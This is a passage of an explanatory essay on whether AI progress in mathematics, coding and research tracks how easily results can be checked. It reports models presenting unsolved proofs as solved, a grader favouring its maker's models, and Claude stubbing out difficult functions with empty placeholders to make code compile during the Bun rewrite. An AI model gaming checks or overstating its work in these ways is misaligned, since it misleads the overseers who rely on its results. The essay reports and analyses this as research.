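Part of this gap exists because USAMO problems are much harder than those on the AIME, the exam through which students qualify. But some of the mistakes are what one would expect from a model trained only on final answers. Models often found a pattern in small cases and treated it as a general rule, which is a good way to find a numerical answer but does not prove a theorem. Nearly all of them also presented unsolved problems as solved.

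One problem asked for every positive integer *k* that makes a certain expression a whole number in all cases. QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly worked out that the even numbers qualify. It then gave only 2 as its final answer, boxed as models learn to do in this kind of training. Petrov and colleagues blame the training for this habit. QwQ scored zero despite finding the right set of numbers, so in this case the gap between finding an answer and proving it did not come from the question's difficulty.

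### How long proofs lagged

Proof-writing soon caught up. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its model had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the minimum for a gold medal. The models wrote full proofs for five of the six problems in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. In 2026 companies claimed perfect scores.

OpenAI's o1 scored 74% on the AIME in September 2024, so proofs followed answers by about ten months, or by six months counting from R1-Zero. Because IMO problems are harder than AIME problems, the part of the lag due to the difficulty of checking proofs is probably shorter still. The claim predicts the order correctly, but proofs came within four months of USAMO scores that might have suggested they were years away.

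An earlier result supports the claim more directly. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points at that year's IMO, one short of gold. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. So AI came close to gold with machine-checkable proofs a year before it won gold with proofs in ordinary language. The comparison isn't perfect, because people translated the 2024 problems into Lean by hand and the systems spent up to three days on a problem.

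### Two ways to mark a proof automatically

A Lean proof is a computer program, and Lean's central component, the kernel, accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that this removes the need to trust the model, but that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Given a formal statement, Lean can determine the rewards in training, as an answer key does. DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way on millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean.

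Lean can reject an otherwise valid proof because of a minor error, as Petrov and colleagues note, so a model gets no credit for coming close. In early 2025, models were also much better at writing mathematics in ordinary language than in Lean.

The alternative is a model grader that reads ordinary proofs. Petrov and colleagues tried three such graders, and gave each the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marking. The table compares the graders' average totals out of 42 with the human marks for five of the models tested.

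| Model that wrote the proofs | Human graders | Claude 3.7 as grader | o3-mini as grader | o4-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January version | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

For training, the inflated marks matter less than the failure to tell good proofs from bad ones. Adding 15 points to every proof's mark would do no harm under GRPO, which only compares attempts with one another. But human graders scored the May version of DeepSeek-R1 six times as high as the January version, while o3-mini gave the January version the higher mark. Training a model on o3-mini's marks would therefore have done little to reward better proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini came much closer to the human marks, but it favoured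 proofs by OpenAI's own models.

Later graders were good enough to use in training proof-writing models. For DeepSeekMath-V2, described in November 2025, DeepSeek trained a grader on proofs that experts had marked, and a second model to check whether the faults the grader reported were real. It then rewarded a proof-writing model for high marks from the grader and for assessing its own proofs accurately. DeepSeek reported a gold-medal score on the 2025 IMO problems and 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

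OpenAI and Google published much less about the systems that won gold in July 2025. OpenAI said its model was general and did not use Lean, but it did not explain the rewards used in training, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the progress came from better graders and how much from skills that carried over from training on final answers. If most of it came from better graders, the case fits Wei's law but makes the law harder to use for forecasting. Proofs were as laborious for people to check in November 2025 as in March, but by November developers had built a machine that could check them.

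### From contest questions to open problems

Final answers remained the easier test as the questions grew harder. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems, each with a final answer that a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it with 50 problems in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% that month on a corrected set of 43 problems. The model then solved the only problem that no AI system had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

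The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The change of set can explain only a little of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% would correspond to about 9% on the rest.

Scores are far lower on problems that nobody has solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 of the 652 that were open in August 2026, chosen for their mathematical interest and difficulty. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so the check is as strict as any in mathematics. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

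Astra scored 97.6% and 3% at about the same time, on two tests whose results a program could check. As with the games, a reliable check did not make every problem easy. The 3%, on the Erdős problems, is also low partly because the set excludes every problem that AI or anyone else had solved by August. By late October, according to Epoch AI, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68. Some of those solutions came from outside the benchmark's fixed budget, so Astra's score from one limited attempt probably understates what AI can do with more.

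It can be harder to establish that a problem is open than to check a proof. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Checking the proofs in Lean would not have revealed this mistake, since the solutions were correct.

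### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Because OpenAI selected what to publish and did not list the failures, nobody can calculate a success rate from these figures.

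The release included Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians must judge the rest by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

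Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, about 2%, were changed because of errors found in the first days, so the overall error rate is still unknown. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the work without a Lean proof, which will be slow to read, partly because some of it is so poorly written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him.

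A Lean proof doesn't verify the written paper if the two contain different arguments. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later compared the Lean code with the written paper and found that the two do not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs. If there are two proofs, the theorem is probably true, but no computer has checked the argument in the paper. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem also allege that OpenAI used their data and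 ideas, which OpenAI denies.

On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more major results, which differed widely in how they could be checked. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI published a Lean version of its disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. But it withheld a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of particle physics while five physicists decided whether they believed it. If that proof is correct, a model will have produced major mathematics that no automatic checker could readily confirm. That would count against the idea that AI can do only tasks whose results are easy to check, though the model may well have learned its skills on problems that were easy to check.

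### Whether the training adds new abilities

These achievements came from models trained with reinforcement learning, but some researchers question how much that training contributed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce.

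Their evidence is based on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that the model solves on only 1% of attempts can look unsolvable after one attempt, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Training can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 1% before training, and on 90% and 0% after. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from about 96% to 50%, because it can no longer solve B.

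Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts scored about 9 percentage points higher before training than after it. On the 2024 AIME, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

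A model that attempts a mathematics problem many times may guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems. In one set of school problems, the original model answered 25 questions correctly in only a few of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. Results were similar in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

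One reply is that solving a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right. For a student who wants help with homework and has no answer key, a rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on the first attempt is a large improvement, whether or not the model already had the ability. The reply is weaker for formal proofs, because Lean can identify the one valid proof among hundreds of failures.

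Another reply is that the training was too short or too simple. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would change the result. Researchers at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* (2025) that a much longer run, on a wider range of tasks, let a small model solve problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its starting abilities. The answers to open problems in 2026 also make it less plausible that the pretrained model could have found every solution within a few hundred attempts, but the companies have not released the models needed to test this.

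Even if Yue and colleagues are right, models can still improve fastest on checkable tasks. Practice would turn rare successes into reliable ones, and the speed of improvement would depend on how much relevant mathematics the model had absorbed in pretraining. Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model did extend what a small model could solve. Imitation, unlike practice, gives the model solutions it would not have found by itself.

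### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) raised the question of whether the checker mattered at all. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, random rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. About three quarters of the gain on this test therefore did not require a checker.

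The effect did not extend to every model. Llama, from Meta, and OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse. Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- **Existing habits.** Random rewards push each kind of answer up about as often as down, so they should cancel out. But the training procedure limits how far one update can change the probability of a word, and this limit, called clipping, can leave a small push towards what the model already tends to do. Qwen already tended to reason in the style of computer code, which helped it solve problems.
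- **Memorised problems.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that the training made Qwen retrieve stored answers.
- **Prompt format.** *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that one experiment left out Qwen's usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. Qwen's scores are very sensitive to such details, so an artificially low starting score could account for some of the gain.
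- **The strength of the starting model.** Some researchers calculate that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and they report gains on models outside the Qwen family too.

*Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the model's starting point matters. Its experiments gave random rewards to versions of OLMo 2 from different stages of training. Two versions changed by different amounts even when they trained on identical attempts with identical rewards. In another test, the questions were strings of random symbols, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction can evidently bring out useful behaviour that random rewards then happen to reinforce.

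Memorisation has the most serious consequences for the mathematics results, because it could also inflate the gains from correct rewards. The best protection is to test on problems written after the model was trained. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the Qwen model, the gains from random rewards largely disappeared. On another set of problems that the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. So the checker does contribute something, but a large gain on an old benchmark is poor evidence of how much. On MATH-500, correct rewards raised the Qwen model's score by only 7.7 percentage points more than random rewards did.

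## Software written against tests

Programmers had automatic checks long before language models existed. A test is a short program that runs a piece of software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test for a function that sorts names might supply "Chen, Adams, Baker" and expect "Adams, Baker, Chen". Developers can use a collection of tests, called a test suite, to grade a model's code much as they would use an answer key to grade its arithmetic, and a computer can run the suite as often as they like.

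### What passing the tests leaves open

Passing a test suite is weaker evidence than a proof in Lean, because the tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. A sorting function that passes its tests might still fail on an empty list or take an hour to sort a million names. Tests also rarely measure whether other programmers can read the code, whether it duplicates code elsewhere in the program, or whether it is easy to change. These qualities matter because people keep changing most software for years.

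METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied 18 real programming tasks attempted by AI agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files by themselves. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that the agents often wrote working code that was hard to use without changes because of its formatting, quality or lack of tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from reviews by the people who maintain the software.

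Models differ a lot in how often their working code is also good code. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives two scores for each model on a benchmark he helps run. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the tasks on the basic count, but 15.9% when the solution also had to satisfy a judge of taste and design. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the figures were 46.5% and 29.1%. The second score depends on how the benchmark defines good taste.

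### From 2% to 95%

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench, the best-known test of AI programming, from 12 open-source Python projects. They collected about 90,000 past changes to these projects and kept the 2,294 that fixed a reported problem, came with tests, and made at least one previously failing test pass. A model receives the problem report and the project's code, and its fix counts only if it passes both the tests for that problem and tests of features that already worked.

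In October 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, and only 4.8% even when the researchers gave it exactly the files the human programmer had changed.

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers remove unfair problems and released the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 95% on this set, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's own report on the model. Because the two sets differ, the rise from 1.96% to 95% somewhat overstates the progress, but removing unfair problems could explain only a small part of the rise.

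The tests for most of these problems were already available in 2023, so they cannot explain why models failed then and succeeded later. One thing that changed was how models worked. Claude 2 had to write its fix in one attempt, using files chosen by a search program, and could not run code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a procedure in which a model can run a command, read the output and decide what to do next. The model doesn't see the tests that determine its score, but it can run its own.

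The benchmark's tests also turned out to be unreliable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular detail that was not in the problem description. One required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

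OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined had been trained on some of the problems or their solutions. When prompted, the models could reproduce details of the original fixes, sometimes word for word.

These two findings make the 95% score harder to interpret. About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are faulty, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. A model that scores 95% must have solved at least 57 of the 82. It may have guessed some of the unstated requirements, or it may have remembered the original fixes.

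OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. Some of the tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Tests are therefore less reliable than an answer key in mathematics. The models have still made large progress, but these scores are not an exact measure of their ability.

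### Greenblatt's estimate

Benchmark problems like these are small. The human fixes in SWE-bench changed 33 lines on average. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that models could already complete far larger jobs when the results were easy to check.

His Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, is about software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few ideas that aren't already on the internet. He estimates that the 50% time horizon on such tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's set of tasks, and thinks a factor of well over 100 is plausible. He had expected a factor of about 4. If the horizon on METR's tasks were ten hours, a factor of 4 would give 40 hours, or one working week, and a factor of 20 would give five working weeks.

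Greenblatt put the actual horizon on 1 March 2026 at between one month and several years, assuming the AI could spend about as much as a person would cost. Part of his evidence came from two software projects he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing instructions, then let a system of AI agents run almost without help. By his estimate, it completed 3 to 12 months of useful work on the projects. One result matched or came close to beating a commercial program in some respects but lacked features and had bugs. The other looked likely to end up worse than the best free program of its kind.

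He also cites a public example from February 2026, when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler, 100,000 lines long, passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites and could build a working version of the Linux operating system, although it relied on GCC, an established compiler, for some steps.

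Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback the agents received. He writes that the check on their work had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would solve the wrong problem. The compiler's weaknesses were mostly in qualities that such tests don't cover well. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off, and Carlini judged the compiler's own code well below an expert's. Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers and languages, was generally impressed. According to Willison's (2026) summary, he concludes that AI is automating implementation, which makes design and judgement more important.

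Greenblatt reports the same weakness. He says AI has poor "taste", meaning poor instincts about choices that aren't straightforward, and that its taste is improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. In his projects, the agents chose priorities badly, tended to stop too early and wrote low-quality code. He later found methods he thinks would have made most of the code acceptable.

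These are one researcher's estimates. Greenblatt has not disclosed what his two large projects were, so others cannot check how long they would take people or how good the results are. He also relies partly on then-unpublished results from METR and Epoch AI, and he calls his horizon estimate tentative.

### Checking during training and during the work

Greenblatt thinks he had underestimated the effect because a check helps in two ways. Developers can use it to train the model, through reinforcement learning of the kind described earlier. The model can also use a check while doing a job, to find its mistakes and correct them. He ranks tasks accordingly, starting with those AI does best:

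1. Tasks that are easy and cheap to check, both for developers and for the model as it works.
2. Tasks that developers can check for training, but that the model cannot easily check for itself.
3. Tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

He believes that performance drops much more between the first group and the second than between the second and the third. If so, losing the check during the work lowers a model's performance more than losing it during training. Wei and Karpathy's argument is mainly about training, so it would not account for the larger effect.

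Checking during the work matters so much for long jobs because a single uncorrected mistake can ruin them. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time and any uncorrected mistake ruins the job. Its chance of finishing *n* steps is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below one half at 14 steps. Now suppose a test catches every mistake and the model may try the step again, with the same chance of success each time. The table gives the longest job the model would still finish at least half the time.

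| Attempts allowed at each step | Chance that a step still fails | Longest job finished at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13 steps |
| 2 | 0.25% | 276 steps |
| 3 | 0.0125% | about 5,500 steps |

The model can finish a job about 400 times as long, even though it is no better at any single step. Retries add only about 5% to the number of attempts, because most steps succeed the first time.

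This depends heavily on how many mistakes the tests catch. If they miss one mistake in ten, about 0.5% of the steps that pass are wrong, and the longest job falls to about 130 steps however often the model retries. Poor design also gets through, because few tests detect it, and it can make every later step harder. Near the end of Carlini's project, new features frequently broke old ones.

Retrying also fails when the model cannot do a step at all. One part of Carlini's compiler had to produce code that fitted into 32 kilobytes, which is trivial to check, but Claude never got it to fit, and its version took up more than 60. This may help to explain why Greenblatt expects a wide gap between moderate and high reliability. If every step carried the same small risk of failure, the horizon at a 90% success rate would be about 15% of the horizon at 50%. Greenblatt forecast that by the end of 2026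 the 50% horizon would be years to decades, but the 90% horizon more like hours or days. He attributes most of the difference to some tasks being harder for the AI than others.

If a job has no test suite, a model can often write one. Greenblatt says this works best when tests are fairly easy to write and run, and when a failed test makes clear what to fix. Several models can write tests separately, which reduces the risk that one model's mistake about the task ends up in both the program and its tests.

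### Porting Bun to Rust

A larger public example began with an existing test suite. Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript and TypeScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written much of it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in this kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes. But Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need a year to rewrite it in Rust.

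*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how Claude did the rewrite in 11 days in May, with up to 64 copies running at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

The main checker was Bun's own test suite. The suite was written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one operating system, it made almost 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. The Zig version also defined the correct behaviour in detail, so Claude had few design decisions to make.

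Claude needed other checks before it could use these tests, because the new program at first could not run at all. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner and Claude wrote a guide to translating Zig into Rust and tried it on three files.
2. Claude translated all 1,448 files. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change and looked only for faults. Sumner writes that "absolutely none of it worked yet".
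3. The Rust compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves and fixed.
4. Once the program ran, each failing test became a job for one copy to fix and others to review. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.
5. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He had confirmed that the tests were really running, and he reports that nobody deleted or skipped any.

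Claude's first translation was therefore unreliable as a whole, and repeated checking turned it into a working program. The checks also needed supervision. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the difficult functions with empty placeholders, which compiled but didn't do the work, much like reward hacking in training. He changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this, and he spent most of the 11 days watching for such problems.

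Even this test suite missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known bugs that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. In Zig it always runs, but in Rust it runs only in debugging builds, so the released version skipped a necessary step. But the rewrite also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. Anthropic has used it in its programming tool Claude Code since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of the tool.

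Bun's developers had built up these tests over years for their own purposes. The rewrite would have been much riskier without them, and most software has far fewer tests.

### Easy to check or easy to split

Bun's rewrite was also easy to divide. Each copy of Claude could take one file, one error or one failing test without understanding the whole program. One reader argued in the discussion of Greenblatt's post that being easy to divide accounts for much of AI's long time horizon on such tasks.

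The reader imagines a very large team whose members know little about the project and work on it only briefly. Each picks a failing test, looks up how the original program behaves, fixes the code and checks that nothing else has broken. Such a team might finish a job that would take one person years, but it would write messy code and make many mistakes wherever there were no tests, as AI tends to do on these jobs. The reader therefore proposes measuring how long each person on such a team would have to work for the team to succeed. By that measure, AI's horizon on Greenblatt's tasks might be a few days or a week.

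Greenblatt broadly agreed and thought a horizon of a few days on this measure was reasonably likely. He added that even a horizon of that length could have large effects, because companies can run many copies of a model, and models may become unusually good at taking over half-finished work.

Easy checking and easy splitting are hard to separate as explanations because a good test suite also helps to divide the work. It gives each worker a small goal and a warning when a change breaks somebody else's part. To tell the two apart, researchers would need tasks that are easy to check but hard to split, such as a program whose parts all depend on one difficult algorithm. If models' horizon on these tasks were still about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, easy checking would be enough to explain the advantage. If it fell close to their horizon on METR's tasks, most of the advantage would come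 from splitting. Tasks that are easy to split but hard to check would also help, such as a manual with hundreds of independent pages that only a person can judge. A long horizon on those tasks would favour splitting as the explanation.

Carlini's project comes close to such an experiment. His 16 agents worked well while they had hundreds of separate failing tests to fix, but got stuck when they had to make the compiler build Linux. That was a single large task, so every agent ran into the same bug and overwrote the others' fixes. They made progress again after Carlini used GCC to compile most of the files, which let each agent look for bugs in different files. It was as easy to check whether Linux worked before this change as after it, which suggests that splitting the task mattered. But comparing the result with GCC's also revealed which files contained the fault, so Carlini had improved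 the check too.

Greenblatt also gave his system a different kind of checkable task, improving a piece of AI research that people had already optimised heavily. The results were easy to measure, but the system made only between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It mostly adjusted details because it was poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them, a weakness that more tests or more workers would not have fixed.

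## Research judgement, where experts must mark the work

Greenblatt's system struggled most with deciding what to try, a skill that researchers call judgement or taste. It includes choosing a question that deserves months of work, picking the experiment most likely to answer it, noticing when a surprising result comes from a bug, and knowing when to give up. No program can mark these decisions reliably, so the claim about verifiability predicts that AI will master them late. This prediction matters for forecasts of explosive AI progress, which assume that AI agents will take over AI research.

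### Why taste is hard to check

A researcher may not learn for about a year whether a new topic led anywhere, and other scientists may need years to decide whether the result matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where developers cannot easily apply reinforcement learning, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

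Even a clear result is weak evidence about the choice that led to it, since luck and hundreds of later decisions also affect a project. As with lucky guesses under GRPO, luck averages out only over a great many attempts, and researchers make very few. Suppose one researcher succeeds in 30% of projects and another in 20%. An 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard would require results from about 290 projects each, but a researcher who starts two projects a year gets through only 60 in 30 years.

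AI agents can work faster than that, but in the case studies described below, each attempt at a research question still took six days and thousands of dollars of computing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero needed about 5.3 million attempts at its exam questions. At $2,000 each, that many research attempts would cost more than $10 billion, not including marking.

Experts also disagree about the finished work. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS had two separate committees review 882 of the submitted papers. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If both had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 38%, so they agreed more often than chance but far less than Wei's objective truth would require.

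This disagreement limits how well expert verdicts work as a check. Suppose each expert judges a research idea correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts then agree on only 68% of ideas. The majority verdict of three experts is right about 90% of the time but takes three times as much expert time. If the experts share a mistaken belief, such as too much faith in a fashionable method, adding more experts who share it doesn't help.

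People can make some research judgement easier to check by doing work in advance, as they do when they write an answer key. They can collect experts' marks for a set of ideas and compare a model's marks with them. They can also take a finished project, hide its results and ask a model which experiment to run next. Developers already use rubrics to train models on open-ended work. With a rubric, they can apply one expert's standards to many attempts, but they still can't tell from it whose standards are right.

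### Two unpublished papers

To get trustworthy expert verdicts, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central question of a strong unpublished paper and then asked the paper's authors to grade the agents' work. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not have seen the answer in their training data, and the authors could judge other attempts well because they had already spent a long time on the question.

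The study covered two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The authors rejected both results.

This is useful evidence because the same agents attempted both the engineering and the research, in the same projects and on the same budget. They succeeded at the engineering, where a failed run or an error message exposes many mistakes, and failed at the research, which only an expert could judge. Kirgis and colleagues preferred this design to sending AI-written papers to blind peer review, which they describe as overstretched, "stochastic" and often poor.

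But two papers are a very small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. The study also had no comparison group of human researchers who started from scratch on the same questions and had six days to work on them. Many of them might have failed too, in which case the results would show that the questions were hard, but not that the agents had worse taste than people.

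### METR's longer and more open tasks

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how AI progresses on long tasks, and until late 2026 they depended almost entirely on automatic checks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and takes an average of their successful times. It then has each model attempt every task six times and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

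chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon), and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

METR can estimate a model's horizon, h, accurately only if the model fails enough tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. By May it was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable, because the best models failed very few of the tasks.

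On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a revised set of tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluate publicly available models on skills that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America, they added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

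Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can finish reportedly doubles every 3.6 months, compared with about every four months before. That would raise growth from about eightfold to about tenfold a year.

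It is harder to measure how long people take on such long tasks, because paying several people to spend weeks on each one is expensive. METR already relied on experts' estimates for some of its older tasks. If the estimates for all tasks were twice the true times, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the rate of growth would stay the same. If only the estimates for the longest tasks were too high, progress would look faster than it was, because only the newest models complete those tasks.

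METR's open-ended tasks required the kind of judgement that AI researchers use. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

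Designing an evaluation is a good test of taste because a design can be detailed, correct and runnable but measure nothing that anyone needs to know. But a score of zero is hard to interpret. If METR's staff had looked at 20 designs, for example, a model that produced a useful one 14% of the time would have had about a 5% chance of producing none. Marking designs only as useful or not useful also hides progress below the threshold, so models might have gone from hopeless designs to nearly useful ones in a year and still scored zero.

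The philosophy task also matters because developers use model graders where no checker exists. A grader that marks arguments worse than people do would pass its poor judgement on to the models it helps to train.

### A lower level or slower progress

These results show that models were worse at judgement than at checkable tasks in late 2026, but not that they were improving more slowly at it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), for example, compared several fields and found that horizons on tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. At one doubling every four months, that gap is a delay of about 21 to 27 months. Self-driving cars did improve more slowly, with one doubling about every 20 months.

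If research judgement lags coding by a fixed time, models will design useful evaluations before long. If it improves at the pace of self-driving, the gap between judgement and coding will keep growing. To tell which is happening, METR would need to give older and newer models the same tasks and have the same people mark all the work.

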